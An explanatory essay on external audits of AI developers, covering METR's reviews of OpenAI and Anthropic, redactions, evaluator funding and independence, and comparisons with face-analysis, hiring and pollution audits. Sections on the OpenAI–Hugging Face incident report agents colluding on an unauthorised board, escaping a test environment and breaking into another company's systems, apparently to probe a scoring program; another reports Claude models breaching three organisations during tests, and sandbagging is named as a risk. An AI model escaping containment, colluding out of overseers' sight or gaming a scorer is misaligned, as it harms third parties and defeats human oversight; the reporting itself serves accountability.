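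An evaluator needs only black-box access to give a model tasks and measure how long the same tasks take a person. METR has evaluated DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen models without the companies' involvement. But a model's score is weaker evidence if the developer trained it on similar tasks, or if the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). To judge either possibility, an evaluator would want to know how the developer trained the model.

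OpenAI reviewed what METR wrote about GPT-5, including a part on an "assurance checklist", before METR published it. According to Lucas Sato of METR, METR then removed details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report it had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato says none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he thinks such a review is reasonable for a public document that nobody intended as formal oversight. However, readers have to weigh OpenAI's assurances without seeing their full wording.

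This evaluation reached at most AAL-1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. It examined one model, and the developer had some influence over what the public could read about it.

### Six days at OpenAI

A model can pass its tests before release and still cause harm when a company uses it internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot considered whether AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions, and in particular start running outside the companies' control. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said so. The pilot came closer to AAL-2 than the GPT-5 evaluation did because it covered more than one model and looked at how companies use AI internally.

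The assessment covered the four weeks up to 16 March. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The assessment could not have covered what OpenAI was running by then. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend stating the conditions under which each conclusion holds, so that it lapses when those conditions change.

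After the attack, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only external investigation. The researchers could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

The investigation still produced findings that nobody outside OpenAI could have reached. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed more at learning how the test's scoring program worked than at stealing the answers.

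Counting agents and messages requires only complete records, but establishing motives is harder. The researchers had no access to the main model, so they had to infer motives from what the agents had written. With access, they could have set up the same test with a scoring program that the agents already understood, and seen whether they still tried to break out. Reading all 70,000 items at one minute each would take nearly 1,200 hours, and three people working ten hours a day for six days have only 180. The researchers would have needed to read a sample or have software read for them, and either could miss an unusual message.

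Deep access to one event does not provide high assurance. The investigation fits AAL-1 better than AAL-2 because OpenAI had agreed to the questions, held the records and controlled the use of the model.

### Reviewing Anthropic's own arguments

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it has asked METR to criticise the reports. Such a review is easier to arrange than an independent assessment, because the company collects the evidence and builds the argument, and the reviewer judges whether the argument holds. But the reviewer may miss a risk that the company did not think of.

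The first review, in October 2025, covered the risk of sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines the company's work. METR agreed with Anthropic's risk assessment. It found the evidence generally clear and reasonably complete, and considered Anthropic's redactions (passages removed before publication) justified on balance. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again shared an unredacted version, and METR again thought the report generally presented the evidence clearly.

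Two months later, METR openly disagreed with Anthropic in its next review. The review covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, where the danger is that a model could take over much of the work of building its successors. METR (2026) published two versions, and the second took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. In that version, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

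Much of the dispute was over a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the sample size, Anthropic's framing, and questions that were not fine-grained enough. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

METR objected to what Anthropic had inferred from the survey. It accepted that the disclosure was real and did not accuse Anthropic of hiding results. An auditor who checked only whether the survey had taken place and whether Anthropic had copied the numbers correctly would have found nothing wrong.

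By the time METR published its review on 8 May, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Neither the risk report nor the review covered the new model, because both dealt only with Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then looked for better evidence than a survey. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The answer matters for safety because, if models help build better models, dangerous abilities may arrive before safeguards are ready.

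METR's review of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff, or about 27 person-weeks in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered models the public had never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that three of these models finished training between July and October 2026 and that a fourth dated from 2022.

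METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, mainly concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this view.

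The estimate rests on an index that combines many test results into a single score for each model. Anthropic has its own version of this index, based on one from the research organisation Epoch AI. METR compared how fast the scores rose in two periods:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before.

An acceleration of 2 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. The result depends as much on the earlier period as on the recent one. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year and then by 19, the acceleration would be 1.9. If better measurements of the older models showed that the earlier rate was 12, the acceleration would be about 1.6.

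| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same question, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's own figure, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is measurement error. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make them a poor comparison. Only the first explanation implies that the acceleration was overstated, so the result depends heavily on which is right.

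METR mentions other possible errors. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at ordinary work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the estimate could prove too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

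A company can also improve its models faster by using more computing power, hiring more people or having better ideas. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Outsiders could not have ruled this out so firmly, because companies rarely disclose how much they use.

METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration in Anthropic's work by October 2026. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic was working at twice its former rate, it would have worked at about 1.2 times the former rate without AI. METR calls its guess substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025.

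Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The employees had put little effort into answering, and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. For example, an engineer who writes a program in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for a training run to finish.

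Interviews were more useful for finding out what the models did. Employees described them mainly as assistants. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that this might soon change. For these findings METR relied on the accounts of about fifteen people, though they were in a better position to know than anyone outside the company.

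METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the following 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power for experiments. It found no convincing evidence of any, but its view changed several times during the assessment, and it said it might be missing some.

The access also seems to have changed the reviewers' minds. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Their conclusion is therefore less likely to reflect their prior expectations, although the data they saw may still have been incomplete.

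This assessment came closer to AAL-2 than METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic because METR analyzed non-public data itself and did not have to start from the company's argument. The assessment still fell short of AAL-2 because it covered one source of risk, not the company's safety practices as a whole. Ruling out deception by Anthropic would have required an AAL-4 audit.

### The public and private versions of a risk report

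During the same weeks, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR had both the public version and a longer private one, so it could check what Anthropic had chosen to tell the public.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was only slightly below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, though it might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

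The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, so an auditor who checked only its accuracy would have had to pass it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR could conclude this only because it had seen how uncertain Anthropic was in private.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing about her colleagues' assessment in comments that thezvi quotes, went further and said that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in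 its safety policy.

Companies use thresholds to decide when to take more precautions, so a dispute over whether a company has crossed one can matter even when both sides think the present risk is low. METR published its review almost four months after the date the judgement applied to. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

### What the redactions cost the reader

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what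 they covered.

METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Publishing it would therefore not have settled the matter for every reader. But the ambiguity makes the redactions matter more, because readers could more safely have accepted a summary of clear evidence, whereas another expert might have reached a different conclusion from this evidence. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

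Redaction affects METR's forecast most. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR said it was not confident in its conclusion about them, so readers know the conclusion and METR's doubts but cannot examine the reasons for either.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who is in charge of its safety policy on scaling, defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He said that details of what was driving the acceleration are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he promised a report with Anthropic's analysis.

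The second reason has merit. If one new training technique explained most of the acceleration, readers would need to know about it to judge whether progress would continue, but disclosing it would let competitors copy it. A company could give the same reason to hide an embarrassing fact about its research, though, and an outsider could not tell the two cases apart. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a commercial interest in what the report disclosed.

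Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version of a report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A second group of reviewers could also read the full report under a confidentiality agreement and state whether they agreed with METR. Neither option would let the public judge the evidence directly, but people would no longer have to rely on one group's reading of it.

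Redactions caused less difficulty in earlier reviews. METR said the redactions to its GPT-5 evaluation did not affect its conclusions, and it judged those to Anthropic's first sabotage report justified on balance. The difference may be that outsiders can often describe what a model does without revealing how a company made it, but explaining why a company's research is speeding up largely means describing its methods.

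### Evaluators with an employee's access

On 15 October 2026, while the assessment was under way, Anthropic announced a more permanent arrangement. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. McCandlish says that the November assessment began well before this arrangement and is separate from it.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers of access.

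| Tier | What the evaluator gets | Who decides what the evaluator publishes |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic has to approve publication |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions that it can challenge in public |
| Third | Access similar to an employee's | Much the same as in the second tier |

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, was in the first tier. It was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

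Even in the third tier, evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR's team must also keep its work from METR colleagues, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

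The exclusion could matter for some questions. Evaluators often read what a model writes while it works through a problem, as the researchers did with the agents' messages at OpenAI. They can learn less from this if the model can work out more without writing anything, which depends on its architecture. An evaluator with an employee's access to everything else might still have to ask Anthropic about the architecture.

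Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, whereas for the November assessment it could remove anything that was not already public. According to news reports, the categories include customer data, legal advice and architecture. An explanation of why research is speeding up does not obviously fit any of these, so a dispute over a similar report would test how narrow the categories are.

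The terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose any limits on access.

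Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority, whereas Anthropic chose METR and can decide whom else to admit. In September, Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern within the British government.

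OpenAI has promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he supports giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have signed a voluntary White House agreement that includes independent evaluations. A promise of outside evaluation can mean anything from a narrow review that needs the company's approval to six people working in its offices.

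### What outsiders could have found without access

METR needed less inside information for its best-known figure than the length of its assessment suggests. Anthropic had already published an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR raised this to 1.9 by adding unreleased models, a small change compared with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But adding those models left less room for dispute. As thezvi notes, someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

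Access mattered more for questions about the company itself. Only someone with internal records could rule out computing power as the cause of the acceleration, or compare a private risk report with the public one. Reviewers also need inside access to test safeguards that customers never encounter. In March 2026, for example, METR tested the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

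OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and news coverage of it show that Hugging Face, the victim of the year's most serious incident, disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Outside researchers arrived later to explain what had happened.

Accidents can also happen during outside testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and that the breaches went back to April. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that the incidents took place in third parties' environments. Cybersecurity evaluators often work with models that have weaker safeguards than the public versions, because the usual safeguards would block the behaviour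 they want to measure. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests such models before release to commit to a set of precautions.

A duty to report accidents would help auditors learn of problems that neither a victim nor a developer chooses to make public. California's SB 53 includes such a duty, but Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger it. The law covers only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, and it excludes what a model does during an evaluation.

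## Do audits of AI systems work, and what makes them fail?

People who say that an audit works may mean that the auditor found a real problem, that the developer fixed it, or that fewer people came to harm. Blind tests and audits of commercial products provide good evidence that auditors can find real problems in AI systems. There is much less evidence about whether developers fix those problems, and almost none about whether audits reduce harm. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) surveyed audits by academics, journalists, regulators, law firms and consultancies, and found that only some led to anyone being held to account.

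### Face analysis before and after an audit

The best-documented repair of an audited system involves software that labels a photographed face as male or female. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They needed only black-box access because they already knew the right answer for every photograph. All three products made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on anyone else.

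Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, 2018 | Error on lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
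| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

All three audited companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. In 2018, Amazon's and Kairos's products had error rates close to those the audited companies had in 2017, which suggests that the audit, rather than industry-wide progress, prompted the repairs. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and the researchers did not choose the audited companies at random, so the comparison cannot establish this. IBM's product still mislabelled about one darker-skinned woman in six.

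It is less clear whether the audit reduced harm. When police have used face recognition and arrested the wrong person, they have usually relied on matching a face against a database, which the audit did not test. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year. Both decisions came during the protests over the killing of George Floyd and after years of campaigning, so nobody can say how much the audit contributed.

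### New York City's law on hiring software

Buolamwini and Gebru chose what to test and published the results themselves. New York City tried to make audits routine by law. Since July 2023, an employer in the city that uses software to screen applicants or staff for promotion has had to obtain a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group:

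impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often.

If the software passes 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has met the law's audit requirement, although it may be sued under other laws.

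Few employers published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not say how many of the other employers had broken the law, because it applies only where software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. An employer with no audit on its website may have ignored the law or concluded that it did not apply.

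The city agency in charge of enforcement found hardly any violations. According to the New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the agency waited for complaints and received two in two years. It also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases. When the staff made test calls to the city's helpline, operators sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place.

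Complaints were unlikely to work well here because rejected applicants rarely know that software rejected them, let alone what the ratio was. Most people misled by a language model don't realise it either. An enforcement agency therefore has to look for violations itself, and it needs staff who can recognise them.

The law failed for reasons that have little to do with the technology, so the lesson should apply to language models too. The measurements used in earlier audits apply less well. Software that labels faces or screens job applications gives one of a few possible answers, so an auditor can count the errors. A language model writes at length on any subject, and auditors have not agreed on what to count. A company that chose a few narrow measures for its audits could improve on those without fixing other problems.

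### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that an auditor's independence changes what the auditor reports comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state already required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news could expect to lose the client.

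The researchers took 473 plants and left about half under the existing rules. For the others, they made four changes.

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so that the plant could not choose a lenient one.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate that covered the cost of taking proper measurements.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat a random fifth of the readings soon afterwards.
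4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were closer to those of the engineers.

The engineers also took readings at plants under the existing rules. Auditors there reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 per cent. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as if they had made up a passing figure instead of measuring.

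Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied. The difference therefore came from the auditors' incentives, not from some firms being better than others.

The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. AI audits lack this kind of evidence, a randomised comparison in which the auditors' reports improved and the harm fell. Gujarat's regulator later began assigning auditors at random.

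The researchers made the changes together, so they could not say how much each contributed. Copying only one, such as central payment, might not produce the same result. It also mattered that the regulator could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off, because this made an honest report a threat to a polluter.

A companion experiment suggests that more frequent checking is not enough. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report that the same regulator roughly doubled its own inspections of randomly chosen plants, with little effect on average emissions. The inspectors found more violations, but most were too small for the regulator to punish.

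### What language-model audits share with Gujarat

Audits of language models in late 2026 look more like Gujarat's old system than its new one.

| Feature | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Language models, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | Donors, governments or the developer |
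| Repeat measurements | None | A random fifth | None as a matter of routine |
| Standard | A legal limit for each pollutant | The same | Mostly thresholds that developers set for themselves |
| Consequence of a bad report | Closure or loss of utilities, if the regulator learned the truth | The same, with truer reports | Mainly publicity, or a change in the developer's plans |

Some of the new rules would be easy to copy in AI audits. For example, a second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first one's tests, as long as the developer kept the same weights and settings. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, but its average score over many runs should be about the same.

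Other parts of an audit do not allow this. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get nearly the same number, but two honest auditors of a language model may notice different faults. This happened when Shenoy, Zang and colleagues asked people to find flaws in research records. Disagreement would therefore be poor evidence that either auditor had been careless. Paying auditors for accuracy would also require a known right answer. Models with planted faults could supply one, and a regulator could license evaluators according to how many of those faults they find and how many false alarms they raise. The score would still be a poor measure of how well evaluators find kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant.

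Random assignment needs a supply of auditors who can replace one another. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. They also specialise, so a developer could not swap SecureBio, which works on biological threats, for a group that studies whether models deceive their users.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews and raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so it would not go bankrupt if a developer stopped cooperating, but it would lose much of its work. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free use of public ones give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. It also shares a building with some of their staff, and some of its own staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies.

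David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have questioned METR's independence on similar grounds, citing its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR's harsher reviews, such as its finding that an Anthropic risk report did not support its own conclusion, suggest that these ties don't decide its judgements, but they don't rule out that METR would have been harsher without the ties. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on both nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties might leave few competent auditors.

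Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises a more ordinary commercial conflict of interest. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic is funding Accenture's part directly because it considers the work urgent, though AFP quotes it as saying the money should eventually come "from pooled or government sources".

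Accenture also makes money by helping other businesses use Anthropic's models. Under a December 2025 deal, the two companies formed a joint business group, planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, and agreed to develop products together for banks, hospitals and governments. A finding that Claude was unsafe could cost Accenture sales. NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluation work mentioned this conflict.

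Accenture is a very large firm with many other clients, so it depends on Anthropic far less than a small evaluator with one customer would. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it test the models. But the people who run the joint business group have their own sales to protect, however small a share of Accenture's total those sales are. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), Koivula and Tlaie cite the precedent of Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

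On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks AI companies to accept five conditions:

- Evaluators should control what they write, and should not belong to an AI company, have other significant business with one, or take payment that depends on their findings.
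- Each company should admit several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should be narrow and subject to a time limit.
- Companies should not sue evaluators or have their funding cut over unwelcome findings.
- Evaluators should have the access of a company's own senior risk assessors, apart from customers' and other outsiders' data, and be able to talk to staff in private.

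Accenture fails the condition about other business if a joint business group and 30,000 trained staff count as significant. Anthropic set out its own criteria a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which rules out evaluators that hold shares in the company they evaluate. This ban would not have disqualified Arthur Andersen, whose conflict came from its fees. Some of the letter's signatories also have an interest in its success, since they run evaluation organisations that compete with Accenture for this work.

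Koivula and Tlaie propose something closer to Gujarat's central pool. AI companies would each pay about 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, or $10 million to $50 million for a leading company on 2025 figures. The fund, run by a non-profit, would choose and pay the assessors, and would replace them after a set period so that none became too attached to one client. The plan is weakest at the start, because the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, would recruit the founding members and provide the first money. Companies would also keep some influence over the fund because it is voluntary and they could leave.

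### What money does not settle

An evaluator with secure funding still depends on the developer for time. According to SecureBio's own disclosure, reported by NPR, OpenAI agreed to give it five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, and SecureBio narrowed its plans to fit but then received only four. NPR notes that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said that outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice of a release.

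Developers can also influence what an evaluator publishes. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. One idea for preventing leaks from embedded evaluators was to have company staff watch them at work. Anthropic said that not all its discussions involved seeking significant control over publication, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR disclosed in the summary of its Claude Opus 5.5 assessment that Anthropic could review and edit the text, though METR approved the final version.

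### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator learns a great deal from talking to staff, who have to feel safe talking to the evaluator. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

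Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. All three feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to retreat from its work with outside evaluators.

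OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the allegation concerned confidential information shared with an outside safety organisation, although OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

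OpenAI has not published its evidence and says it generally keeps such matters private, so an outsider cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule and OpenAI applied it more strictly because they were critics.

What the remaining staff believe affects audits more than who is right in the dispute. Balesni says that former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). KJZZ reports that all three researchers also warned of a chilling effect on former colleagues in their public letter, though these accounts come from one side of the dispute. If they are right, an evaluator with a desk, a laptop and every document could still miss what an engineer would otherwise have mentioned in conversation.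 Written rules about what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both employees and the company, since either could point to them.

The evaluators' open letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but it does not ask for the same protection for employees who talk to them. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to managers inside the company, but it may not protect those who tell a private evaluator.

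### Laws and pledges

The value of an audit rule depends on whom it binds, what standard the auditor holds the company to, and what the auditor is allowed to see. The table lists the main rules and proposals for AI, with two older audit laws for comparison.

| Rule | Who must have an audit | Against what standard | With what access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary; the AI Office has had enforcement powers over the underlying Act since August 2026) | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, with exceptions | The company's own criteria for acceptable risk | Free and "appropriate", without practical detail |
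| White House accord (signed September 2026, voluntary) | The six companies that signed | None that the companies share | Not settled |
| California's SB 813 (2025 text) | Nobody; developers may seek certification | Rules of a private body that the state has approved | Set by that body |
| California's AB 1405 (2025 text) | Nobody; it regulates the auditors | Rules on auditors' conduct | Not covered |
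| New York City's hiring law (in force) | Employers that use certain screening software | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | Records of past decisions, or test data |
| EU Digital Services Act (in force) | Platforms and search engines with over 45 million monthly users in the EU | The Act's own duties | All relevant data and premises, and answers to questions |

The Code of Practice comes closest to requiring outside evaluation of language models across a large market. Signing is voluntary, and NPR calls such evaluation a recommendation under the AI Act, but a company that signs must have qualified outsiders evaluate any model that poses systemic risk. It is exempt if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if it searched early enough and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception could matter while there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations. Kahn (2026),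 in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, adds that companies must let outside evaluators use such models without charge. The company still selects the evaluator and writes the criteria. Companies that do not sign must satisfy the AI Office in some other way, and Meta refused to sign when the Code came out in 2025.

In the White House accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, as Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* notes. CNBC reports that the companies' plans leave open who will pay the evaluators, what they may see and who they will report to.

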